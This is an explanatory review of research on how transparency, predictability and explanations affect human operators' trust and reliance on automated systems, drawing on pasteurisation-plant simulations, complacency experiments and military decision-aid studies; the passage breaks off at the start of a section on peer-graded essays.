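# How Transparency and Predictability Affect Operators' Trust in Automated Systems

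## Trust, reliance and what an operator can know about a machine

An automated system does work that a person would otherwise do, such as gathering data, interpreting them, choosing between options or carrying out an action. Examples include autopilots, alarm systems, chemical plant controllers and the language models that answer questions in an office. Most of these systems still have an operator, who supervises or uses the system and can override it. The operator must repeatedly decide whether to leave the task to the machine or step in. Psychologists and engineers have studied that decision for about fifty years, mostly as a question of trust.

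Operators can know how regularly a machine behaves and why it behaves that way. Experiments only partly support the idea that people trust a machine more the better they know it. Telling operators more about a system has sometimes raised their trust, sometimes left it unchanged, and sometimes lowered it or led them to accept more bad advice.

### Trust and what people do with it

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives one of the two most cited definitions of trust. It defines trust as an attitude: the operator's expectation that the system will help her reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. The main rival definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude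 shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act. Other factors can intervene, so an operator may trust a controller but not use it because she has no time to switch it on or trusts her own manual control more.

Reliance is the act at the end of the chain: leaving the task to the system, or acting on its output. Where the system gives recommendations, compliance is the share of them that the operator follows. (Some researchers use the pair more narrowly, with compliance for acting when an alarm sounds and reliance for doing nothing while it stays silent.)

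*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people can rely on things they do not much trust, sometimes because they have no choice. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) could have asked their instructors and teaching assistants, whom they thought more credible than AI systems, but they turned to the AI because it was socially easier to ask. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what operators did, and across studies the correlation between the two is low.

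### An aid that is right four times in five

Suppose a program recommends one of two roads for a supply convoy. On each trip exactly one road is right, and the program picks it 80 times in 100. Four operators use the program. The first follows every recommendation. The second always sends the convoy down the other road. The third has heard that the program is right 80% of the time and follows 80% of its recommendations, chosen at random. The fourth has some idea of when the program goes wrong and uses that to decide which recommendations to follow.

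| Operator | Good advice accepted (of 80) | Bad advice rejected (of 20) | Right roads (of 100) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| Never follows | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| Follows 80% at random | 64 | 4 | 68 | 80% |
| Follows selectively | 72 | 15 | 87 | 77% |

If *p* is the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of good advice the operator accepts and *r* the share of bad advice she rejects, then her share of right decisions is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Compared with always following the advice, she loses one right decision for each good recommendation she rejects and gains one for each bad one. The selective operator rejected 8 good recommendations and 15 bad ones, so she chose the right road 7 more times than the operator who always follows. If she had no way of telling good advice from bad, she would have done best to follow the program every time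 and accept 20 errors. Lee and See also recognize that relying on imperfect automation can be the right policy even though some outcomes will be wrong.

Calibrated trust matches what the system can do, so that the operator accepts good advice and rejects bad. The third operator shows why a correct overall level of trust is not enough for this. Lee and See distinguish calibration in the narrow sense, the match between trust and capability, from resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes degrees of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. The third operator, who follows advice at random, has the right average level of trust but no specificity.

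Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, name four outcomes: accepting good advice is proper use, rejecting good advice is disuse, accepting bad advice is misuse, and rejecting bad advice is proper disuse. When there are more than two options, a fifth outcome is possible, because the operator can reject the machine's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

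Compliance alone doesn't show most of this. The last two operators in the table differ by only three points in compliance, but one chose the right road nineteen more times than the other. Yet *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have often treated the number of times users follow a prediction as a sign of both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

### Why a rise in trust is not a success in itself

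*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes an experiment in which 25 pilots in a flight simulator received an automated warning of an engine fire. All 25 shut the engine down, although the other engine readings were normal and nothing else indicated a fire. They also missed 55% of the automation failures, such as incorrect data, that the experimenters introduced without a warning, and more experienced pilots were less likely to notice them. This looks like complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants.

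On 2 April 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery, part of a highly automated US missile-defence system, classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, that order was enough to start an engagement seconds later, and the pilot was killed. Investigators partly blamed the operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". A questionnaire given to the crew the day before would presumably have shown high trust in the system.

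Too little trust is also a problem. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. They advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and Chen and colleagues write of their own proposals that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". Information that reveals a system to be poor should lower trust in it. An experiment that reports only higher trust ratings therefore omits the most important finding, whether the machine deserved them. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study in explainable AI, uses a different test, which is whether users recognise the situations in which the system is less reliable and change what they do.

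### Performance, process and purpose

An operator needs information about a machine to decide when to rely on it. Lee and See sort this information into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does now and has done in the past. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and for what range of uses.

With the convoy program, performance knowledge is its record of choosing the right road 80 times in 100. From this, the operator can expect about two errors in the next ten recommendations, but she cannot tell which two. Process knowledge might be that the program ranks roads from satellite images taken at dawn, which gives her reason to doubt it if the weather has changed since. Purpose knowledge might be that its makers meant it for paved roads, so she should hardly consult it on dirt tracks. Process and purpose knowledge let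 her judge which recommendations to trust before she sees how they turn out. Performance knowledge can also help with this if the record shows where the errors occurred as well as how many there were.

People also use one kind of knowledge about a machine to infer another. They watch a controller and infer its method, or read what it is for and guess how well it will perform. Trust suffers when these inferences clash with what they observe. It tends to be steadier when it rests on several kinds of knowledge than when it rests on one. According to Lee and See, people don't acquire the three kinds in a fixed order. A newcomer who has read a description of the machine's purpose but never seen it run may begin with something like faith and learn only later how dependable it is.

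### Predictable, reliable, transparent, understood

Lee and See group predictability with reliability under performance, though they put predictability under process when they classify an older scheme. Distinguishing reliability from predictability is useful. Reliability is how often the system is right or works as intended. Predictability is how well the operator can foresee what the system will do next, with or without knowing why.

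A clock that always runs ten minutes slow is never right, but it is predictable, so anyone who knows about the fault can correct for it by adding ten minutes. Lee and See report that people will likewise rely on a faulty automated system if they know about the fault beforehand. If an aid is right 80% of the time and errs at random, an operator can know its overall reliability exactly and still be unable to tell whether the next answer will be wrong.

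Transparency means giving the operator information about a system's actions, the reasons for them, its confidence level and the outcomes it predicts. This does not guarantee predictability. For example, someone who has a chess program's full source code may still be surprised by its next move.

Understanding is what the operator has grasped about the system. Psychologists describe it as a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works that a person uses to explain and predict its behaviour. Much of the literature does not separate understanding from transparency. Chen and colleagues treat transparency as a quality of the interface, whereas *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) treats it as the operator's awareness. The difference matters because most experimenters vary what is on the screen and then measure trust. If trust does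 not change, the information may not have helped, or the operators may not have taken it in.

Railway signallers can understand an automated system that isn't very transparent. In parts of Britain, a program called Automated Route Setting sets train routes from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers rely on experience to judge when to step in. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed experienced signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes and compared what they did with their answers to a questionnaire. The questionnaire asked separately about reliability, competence, predictability, understandability and several other dimensions. Understanding mattered most among the signallers, whereas laboratory studies had usually found that reliability and competence did.

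A likely explanation is that signalling equipment has to be very reliable before anyone installs it, so its reliability varies too little to have much effect on trust. The study was observational, so it cannot show whether understanding the program produced trust or whether signallers who were comfortable with the program also felt they understood it.

### Sorting the information: the SAT model and Lyons's model

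Many experiments on transparency base their conditions on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues proposed at the US Army Research Laboratory. "Agent" here means software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. The model draws on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what comes next. For example, a fighter pilot sees three aircraft, infers their goal from their formation and position, and estimates the chance of an attack. SAT describes what an operator would need in order to do the same for a machine.

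- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. *Take the north road.*
- **Level 2** covers the reasons and constraints behind them. *There is dense fog on the south road.*
- **Level 3** covers projected outcomes, their likelihood and the uncertainty around them. *Arrival in 40 minutes, probably; it is unclear whether the fog will spread north.*

Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels need not build on one another. An operator in a hurry may do well enough with the proposed action and its likely result, without the reasons. A later paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), calls the levels independent and extends the model to two-way communication, in which the machine also receives information about the human's goals and reasoning.

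Experimenters have mostly made the levels of transparency cumulative. The first display shows only the system's actions, the second adds its reasons, and the third adds its projections. Some experimenters add uncertainty separately as a fourth level. "More transparency" in these studies therefore means both a different kind of information and more information on the screen. Chen and colleagues expected the additional information to increase workload, the mental effort that a task demands, unless designers integrated it well into the display.

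A year earlier, Lyons (2013) had taken a broader view of transparency in *Being Transparent about Transparency*. He argues that a robot's operator needs to know its purpose, its current task and progress, its method of analysis and what it has detected in its surroundings. The operator also needs to know what the system registers about who is responsible for which job and whether the operator is tired or overloaded. Lyons suggests supplying this information through both training and the interface. Training suits background information, such as what the robot is for and how it reaches decisions, while a display can keep up with a changing task. He warns that too much information on the display may confuse people. He is also wary of studies in which novices meet a robot for a short session, since a deep understanding of the system could change how they see it and how far they rely on it.

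### What "not linear" could mean

If the relationship between transparency and trust were linear, each equal increase in information would raise trust by the same amount. Instead, returns could diminish, with each increase adding less trust than the last until more information has no effect. The effect could also reverse, so that further transparency lowers trust or worsens decisions. Or transparency might have an effect only under certain conditions, such as when operators are inexperienced or the machine has just made a mistake. An average across all operators would then show a weak effect that is accurate for few of them.

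As operators get more information about a system, their trust ratings can level off while their decisions keep improving, or rise while their decisions get worse. A reversal in trust may even be desirable if operators have learned that the system is bad. In her review of early experiments with military agents, Bhaskara found that giving operators the agent's reasons generally improved their performance, that adding still more information sometimes harmed it, and that the results for trust were inconsistent.

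A study that compares only no explanation with a full one cannot detect a bend in the effect of transparency, because a straight line fits any two points. Detecting a bend takes at least three levels. Even then, if the top level differs from the one below by adding a statement of uncertainty, a drop at the top could come from the amount of information or from that statement. Separating the two requires a further condition that varies one without the other.

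## A simulated pasteurisation plant: how predictable behaviour shapes trust

Some of the most cited findings about trust in machines come from experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) had people run the plant with an automatic pump that was not always accurate. John Lee (1992), the Lee of Lee and See, reported four more experiments on a similar plant in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, done under Moray's supervision. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt Muir and Moray's plant and repeated their experiment.

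In the rebuilt version, the experimenter told operators only that equipment problems might make manual or automatic control less effective in some plants. They had to learn the rest by watching the pump, so the experiment is a fair test of how predictability affects trust when operators get no further explanation.

### The task and the faults

Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the main vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator controls the heating by hand. She can type in a target rate for the pump or leave it to an automatic controller that matches the pump's rate to the flow of incoming milk. She tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible while keeping about 500 litres in the main vat. If the vat runs dry, the plant shuts down.

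The experimenters altered the pump's response and its display. In Jieun Lee's version, the pump delivered exactly the rate requested, always 10% more, or a rate that varied randomly around the target. The display was accurate, always read 10% high, or varied randomly. Operators trained for at least eight sessions, then completed four runs of each of the nine combinations. After every run, they marked on a 100-millimetre line how much they trusted the pump.

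Suppose an operator wants 20 litres a second. With the constant error, the pump delivers 22, but an operator who has noticed this can request about 18.2 and get 20. The random error had a standard deviation of 2% of the target, so the pump would usually deliver between 19.2 and 20.8. This error is much smaller, but the operator can't correct for it by adjusting her request.

### What the faults did to trust

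Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators who distrusted one function of a component came to distrust its other function too, but their distrust did not spread to independent components. Balfe and colleagues, summarising this literature, note that small errors can greatly reduce trust, while operators become less sensitive as errors grow.

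According to Jieun Lee's account of the original results, trust tended to grow with use when the pump was accurate or its error was constant, but not when the error varied. This is the main evidence from the plant that people can come to accept a fault they can predict. Muir and Moray are more guarded in their own summary, saying that trust changed very little with experience, with a few notable exceptions.

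The replication only partly supports the idea. Jieun Lee recruited twelve male students and analysed the data from nine, because the other three had let their plants crash. The nine students' average trust ratings, out of 100, were as follows.

| Pump's response | Honest display | Display always 10% high | Display varies at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 83.8 | 82.5 | 74.7 |
| Always 10% high | 80.2 | 75.9 | 72.8 |
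| Varies at random | 84.9 | 78.6 | 77.4 |

Trust averaged 83.0 with the accurate display, 79.0 with the constant error and 74.9 with the random error, the order one would expect if predictability matters. The difference between the accurate and random displays was statistically significant. Errors in the pump itself did not produce the same order. Operators trusted the randomly varying pump as much as the exact one (both averaged 80.3) and the pump with a constant error least (76.3), although these differences were not significant. Trust in the randomly varying pump also rose over the four runs, from 76.9 to 80.4.

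The sizes of the errors probably explain much of this. The constant error was five times the standard deviation of the random one, and operators lost more milk with it: their performance score was 90.8, compared with 95.1 with the random error. So the experiment compared a large foreseeable fault with a small unforeseeable one. It is also doubtful how many operators foresaw the constant fault, since they could predict it only if they had worked out what it was. Nine of the twelve said afterwards that they had known errors were present, but they could not say how the control errors differed from the display errors.

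### How trust recovered

John Lee's first experiment tracked operators' trust during temporary and continuing faults. Both kinds affected trust over several trials rather than all at once. According to Jieun Lee's account of the work John Lee published with Moray, trust was lowest when the fault first appeared, then partly recovered even while the fault continued. Operators may have regained trust because they were learning to work around the fault.

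Lee and Moray described this with a time-series model, in which trust on one trial depends partly on the trial before. In an invented example, one fault lowers trust by 20 points, and 60% of any shortfall carries over to the next trial. After *k* further trials without a fault, the shortfall is 20 × 0.6^*k*. It falls to 12 points, then 7.2, then 4.3, so trust recovers quickly at first and then slowly.

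Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted the model for fighter cockpits. They explain that Lee and Moray included only the previous trial because adding the one before it did not improve the fit. In a model like this, older faults still affect current trust, but only through their effect on trust in the previous trial.

### Choosing between manual and automatic control

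Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between trust and use. Operators used automation they trusted and preferred manual control when they distrusted it. John Lee found that predicting use also required knowing how confident operators were in their own manual control. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automation explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. Some of that explained variance came from the bias terms, which matched operators' general attitudes to automation, rather than from trust in this plant.

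Operators were also more willing to stop using the automation than to start using it. In Lee and Moray (1992), *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. When disturbances instead impaired their manual control, very few switched to automatic, and the rest continued by hand even when this led to catastrophic failure. This reluctance may depend on the disturbance, since Balfe and colleagues describe work on the simulated plant in which people did use the automation once they could no longer control the process manually.

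Habit was even stronger in the replication. Jieun Lee's operators left the pump on automatic 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original experiment. Three used only manual control, three used only automatic, and average automatic use stayed between 60% and 68% in all nine conditions, whatever was wrong with the pump. Trust and automatic use did correlate, at 0.31, but that figure pools 324 ratings from nine people, so it may mostly reflect differences between people who had settled on one mode, rather than operators changing modes as their trust changed. Operators who always run the pump by hand also have little chance to discover that the automatic controller is better than they thought.

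### Does trust begin with predictability?

Muir based her theory of how trust develops on 1985 research on close relationships by the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna. They proposed that trust between partners first rests on predictability, meaning that the other person behaves consistently. With more experience, it comes to rest on dependability, a judgement about the person's character rather than particular acts. Finally, it rests on faith, the confidence that the partner will remain caring in situations neither has yet faced.

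Muir applied the same sequence to machines. Her questionnaire asked how far operators could predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment, how far they could count on it to do its job, and how well it would cope with other system states in future. At several points in the experiment, the researchers checked which of these answers best predicted overall trust. If the theory was right, predictability should have been the best predictor at first.

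Muir and Moray found that trust developed in the reverse order, starting with faith, then dependability, then predictability. This fits Lee and See's point that newcomers can know a machine's purpose before they have seen it run.

Later experiments did not reproduce the reversed order either. In Jieun Lee's replication, dependability was the best predictor at every point, from the first use of the automatic pump to the experimental sessions, and it alone accounted for 86% to 92% of the variance in trust. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two more experiments on the plant. In both, dependability came first, followed by predictability and faith. *Measurement of trust over time in hybrid inspection systems* describes an experiment in which people worked alongside automated inspection systems. Faith was among the predictors throughout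 for two of the three systems, and predictability emerged later for one of them.

None of these experiments found the sequence that Rempel and colleagues proposed, but they are weak evidence that dependability comes first instead. Being able to "count on the pump to do its job" is very close in meaning to trusting the pump, so a strong correlation between the two answers is unsurprising. Jieun Lee's regressions also used data from only nine people, whose answers to the three questions were strongly correlated with one another. In such data, a few ratings can determine which predictor appears strongest. In her later experiment with engineering students, faith became the dominant predictor among those who had understood how all the plant's subsystems worked. This result deserves a follow-up, because it may mean that people need some understanding of a mechanism before they will trust it in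 situations they haven't seen.

### Steady reliability and complacency

Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation in these plants, the less they monitored it. In John Lee's fourth experiment, operators likewise checked the automation more often when they did not trust it. Monitoring less is sensible if the automation deserves the trust. But operators might also become complacent about a machine that behaves badly, simply because it has behaved the same way for long enough.

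*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people that tested this. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a technical report, describes what is evidently the first experiment, in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored four meters and corrected malfunctions. When the routine missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the operator had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

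Every ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For one group, the routine's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half the group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the manual tasks, but warned them that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

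The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. From the second block onwards, the group with the changing routine caught significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. They were no slower to respond and did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so they did not catch more failures by neglecting their other tasks.

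High reliability does not explain the complacency. People whose routine consistently missed seven malfunctions in every block had good reason to watch the meters, yet Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the people whose routine missed two. With perhaps six people in each subgroup, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference, but it gives no sign that a consistently poor record kept people alert. The researchers had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a view of a device when they first encounter it and repetition then strengthens that view.

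An operator could correct the pump's constant error every time, but the monitoring routine, like the convoy program, was predictable only on average. Operators could find out which malfunctions it had missed only by continuing to check the meters.

The effect depended on people having other work to do. When Parasuraman and colleagues asked people only to watch the meters, the participants caught failures very efficiently whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable. Most real operators have other work, and experience doesn't seem to protect them from complacency. In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

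### When the machine changes

For the last twenty minutes of the flight experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues imitated a catastrophic failure by switching off the automatic routine without changing the operators' task. The group used to constant reliability began to catch more malfunctions, but never as many as the group used to varying reliability.

The pasteurisation plant shows how a correct prediction can go wrong in the same way. An operator who has learned to ask for 18.2 litres a second when she wants 20 can run a faulty pump as well as a sound one without knowing why it over-delivers. If an engineer repairs the pump overnight, the same habit leaves her 9% short. If she knew that the excess came from, say, a badly set valve, she would have a reason to drop the correction as soon as she heard about the repair. Otherwise she has to notice the shortfall and relearn how the pump behaves,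 which is harder if she has stopped checking.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had made a similar point about process operators in general. They usually have to take over from automation when something is wrong with the process, which calls for unusual actions. They can only devise new strategies that work if they know enough about how the process behaves.

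## A soldier-detection aid: what happens when people learn why it makes mistakes

Operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant had to work out the pump's faults for themselves. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) told some people why an automated aid might make mistakes. Those people trusted and relied on the aid more, even when their trust was unwarranted.

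### From high expectations to distrust

The researchers ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students viewed slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and indicated whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated decision aid helped them, but it was sometimes wrong.

At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they were told why the aid might err. Dzindolet and colleagues report that trust and reliance were both higher with this explanation, "even when the trust was unwarranted", so it did not help people tell a good aid from a bad one. They also called for more valid and reliable self-report measures of trust, which is a reason to give more weight to the change in reliance than to the change in trust ratings.

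Dzindolet's group had already found that what people say about machines differs from how they use them. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (2002) reports three visual detection experiments with nearly 275 students. In questionnaires, the students favoured automated aids over human ones, but during the task they were more likely to disuse the automated aids. They were also biased towards relying on themselves over either kind of aid. The likely cause is that people believe machines perform perfectly, so they lose trust when they see one fail. Researchers now call this the perfect automation schema.

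A simple calculation shows how one error could reduce trust so much. Suppose an operator thinks there is an 80% chance that an aid is perfect and a 20% chance that it is poor, meaning wrong three times in ten. After a single error, she must conclude that the aid is poor, however many correct answers follow. Now suppose she instead thinks there is an 80% chance that the aid is good, meaning wrong once in twenty times, and a 20% chance that it is poor. After one error, she should put the chance that it is good at 40%. If nine correct answers follow, that chance rises to 91%. Her trust can recover because she expected even a good aid to make some mistakes.

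*Don't Let Me Down* (2006) describes an experiment in which researchers gave participants low, neutral or high initial expectations of an automated collision avoidance system, which then either raised false alarms or missed hazards. Controlling these expectations tests the first part of the sequence better than asking newcomers what they expect.

### The argument that a reason restores trust

The case for telling people why an aid fails can be set out in five steps.

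1. People expect an automated aid to be almost perfect.
2. When they see it make an obvious mistake, they conclude that it is generally poor.
3. If they know a reason for the mistake, they can conclude instead that the aid is sound but has a particular weakness.
4. They then trust it more, and so rely on it more.
5. Relying on it more improves their decisions.

The soldier-detection studies support the account that people start with high expectations of an aid and lose trust in it after it errs. They also show that explaining why the aid might err raises trust and reliance, but it is less clear that the reason itself has this effect. Anyone who learns why an aid might err also learns that it will err, and in the calculation above that was enough to protect trust. A researcher could separate the two effects by warning one group that the aid makes mistakes, giving a second group the same warning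 with the real reason, and giving a third a plausible but false reason. If all three groups trusted the aid equally, the content of the explanation would hardly matter.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can change how people rate a machine's competence when its performance has not changed. *What did my car say?* (2025) reports a simulated driving study in which 232 people experienced an autonomous car that explained its decisions, sometimes wrongly. People rated the car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, although the driving was identical. Good explanations might also raise confidence in a car that drives badly, though this finding does not show that.

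In the soldier-detection studies, trust and reliance rose together, though Lee and See note that trust does not always lead to reliance. The weakest part of the argument is therefore its last step, that more reliance leads to better decisions.

### When more reliance helps

Suppose an operator is right about 75% of slides on her own. She follows the aid on 40% of slides, chosen without regard to whether it is right, and uses her own judgement on the rest. After hearing why the aid makes mistakes, she follows it on 70%. If the aid is right 90% of the time, her accuracy rises from 81% to 85.5%. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, her accuracy falls from 69% to 64.5%. The explanation increases her reliance on the aid by the same amount in both cases, but this helps her only when the aid is more accurate than she is.

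An explanation that raises reliance on every aid might still do more good than harm if most aids are good and people use them too little. Recent evidence suggests that people do tend to underuse diagnostic aids, and so typically perform worse with them than they could. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people did a detection task with and without such an aid. They used the aid less efficiently as it became more useful.

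That would justify the explanation as a way to encourage people to use the aid, but it would not show that they had learned anything they could use to judge a particular slide. Knowing why the aid made an error can lead an operator to stop holding it against the aid without helping her spot the next one. A designer who wants calibrated trust would do better to give people information that raises their reliance on a good aid and lowers it on a bad one.

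### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested information of that kind in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. They modelled their aid on a device meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. Bryant (2009) explains how the device works in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of the Canadian defence project that included the experiment. A unit on the soldier's gun sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the device reports "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a neutral person or a friend whose transponder is not working.

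Twenty-four people did a simulated identification task with and without the aid. The aid's reliability varied during the experiment, and the experimenters told half of the participants how reliable it was. The trust questionnaire, which *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) reproduces, included general items such as "I am wary of the aid". It had separate items on whether participants trusted blue lights to indicate soldiers and red lights to indicate terrorists, so a participant could report trusting one signal and doubting the other.

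To measure reliance, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two things apart (sensitivity) from how readily she chooses one of them (response bias). A soldier who sees a figure in poor light has some evidence that it is an enemy. She has to decide how strong that evidence must be before she shoots. If *q* is the chance that the target is an enemy before she considers what she can see, she should shoot when her evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend, where

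β = ((1 − *q*) / *q*) × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy).

This example assumes, for simplicity, that the two errors are equally bad and that no targets are neutral. If half of all targets are enemies, β is 1 without the aid. If the aid reports "unknown" and 80% of such targets are enemies, β falls to 0.25, so the soldier should shoot on much weaker evidence. If only 60% are enemies, β should be 0.67. A soldier who believes the figure is 80% when it is 60% will shoot too readily and kill more friends.

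Wang and colleagues measured reliance as the difference in response bias between the aided and unaided conditions. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) similarly treats the gap between a person's cutoffs after different signals from a system as a sign of how much weight she gives it. The advantage over counting how often people follow advice is that researchers can calculate the best cutoff and see whether a person relies on the aid too much or too little.

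Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their response bias more appropriately as that reliability changed. Those who did not know had to estimate it, which Bryant reports they found difficult. In his summary, he makes a stronger claim than the journal article's abstract does, writing that disclosure "led to appropriate trust in, and reliance on, the system". Because each group had only twelve people, it is safer to conclude only that disclosure brought people closer to the right amount of reliance.

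People who believed that the aid was reliable tended to trust its feedback, and people who trusted its feedback tended to rely on it, but belief in its reliability did not correlate with reliance. Bryant takes this to suggest that belief affects reliance through trust. That is possible, but the pattern is weak evidence for it. If belief affected reliance only through trust, and each link had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between belief and reliance would be about 0.25, which a study of 24 people would probably miss. In a second experiment from the same project, how people activated the aid and the form of its feedback affected their trust but generally not their reliance.

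Telling operators how reliable an aid is can raise or lower their trust, since a figure of 95% gives them reason to use the aid more and 55% gives them reason to use it less. In the soldier-detection studies, explaining why the aid made mistakes raised trust whether or not the aid deserved it. The two sets of studies used different tasks and measures, so they do not show which kind of information works better for the same people with the same aid.

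However, soldiers may not be able to get the figure. Jamieson, one of the researchers, said in Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot* that developers do not want to disclose how reliable their targeting aids are because the information is sensitive. His group instead tries to work out how effective an aid would need to be to help soldiers.

A figure from a test may also be wrong in the field. Suppose a quarter of friendly transponders fail. In a place with 100 enemies and 100 friends, the device reports "unknown" for all the enemies and 25 of the friends, so 80% of unknown targets are enemies. In a place with 40 enemies and 160 friends, the same device reports "unknown" for 40 of each, so only 50% are enemies. A soldier there who has only memorised the 80% figure will dangerously overestimate the chance that an unknown target is an enemy. Knowing that friends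 with dead transponders also show up as unknown gives a soldier a reason to be more careful where there are more friends around.

### How often, why and when

Bhaskara counts several things as transparency, including understanding why an agent behaved as it did, how reliable it is and its tendency to make errors. An operator who knows how often a system fails can decide how much to rely on it overall. Knowing why it fails tells her the cause of its errors, but to reject a particular piece of bad advice, she needs to recognize when an error is likely.

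In an invented example, a detector reports a soldier in 100 photographs. Seventy reports are right. In the other 30, the detector has mistaken a tree's shadow for a person. Each photograph appears too briefly for the operator to see a soldier or a shadow, but it is marked with the time it was taken. Thirty-six of the reports are for photographs taken after 5 p.m., when shadows are long, and 26 of those are false. Three operators use the detector, and each knows one thing about it.

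| What the operator knows | What she does | Soldiers accepted (of 70) | False reports rejected (of 30) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often: 70% of reports are right | Accepts every report | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Why: shadows can look like people | Accepts every report | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| When: most reports after 5 p.m. are false | Rejects reports after 5 p.m. | 60 | 26 | 86 |

The operator who knows that shadows can mislead the detector may well trust it more than the one who knows only the percentage, because its mistakes seem understandable. But her decisions are no better, because she cannot see which photographs contain a misleading shadow. Only the operator who knows about the time of day can reject false reports selectively. She also rejects ten reports of real soldiers, so her policy is worthwhile only if missing a soldier is less than 2.6 times as bad as acting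 on a false report.

Knowing how often the system fails was more useful in the combat identification task because participants could see the target. They could combine the aid's feedback with their own evidence, and use the reliability figure to decide how much of that evidence they needed. The operator in the invented example has no evidence of her own, so she can only apply the same percentage to every photograph.

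Knowing why a system fails can help an operator predict when it will fail. An operator who knows that shadows cause errors might work out that they are longer in the evening and start checking the time. This works only if the errors have a regular cause, the operator can detect that cause or some sign of it before she decides, and she has time to look. Many failures of real automation have regular causes. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, designed an experiment with 60 command-and-control teams around such systematic failures. If the operator cannot detect the cause, a designer could have the detector show its confidence with each report, which helps if that confidence drops when the detector is likely to be wrong.

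An operator can also know when a system fails without knowing why, but then a change may mislead her, as the overnight pump repair misled the plant operator. The long shadows that cause false reports appear earlier in midwinter, so an operator who has only learned to ignore reports after five will accept false ones at three.

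## Peer-graded essays: trust rose with some explanation and fell with more

The soldier-detection studies compared students who heard why the aid might make mistakes with students who heard nothing, so they can't show whether a fuller explanation would have raised trust further. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) compared three levels of explanation in an online course where an algorithm calculated essay grades from classmates' marks. Among learners who got a lower grade than they expected, trust was higher with some explanation than with either almost none or the most.

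A dispute in a university class inspired the experiment. Each teaching assistant had marked different students' homework, and some marked more harshly than others. The students calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but they were upset again when the instructor announced both the original and the corrected grades.

### Three messages about a grade

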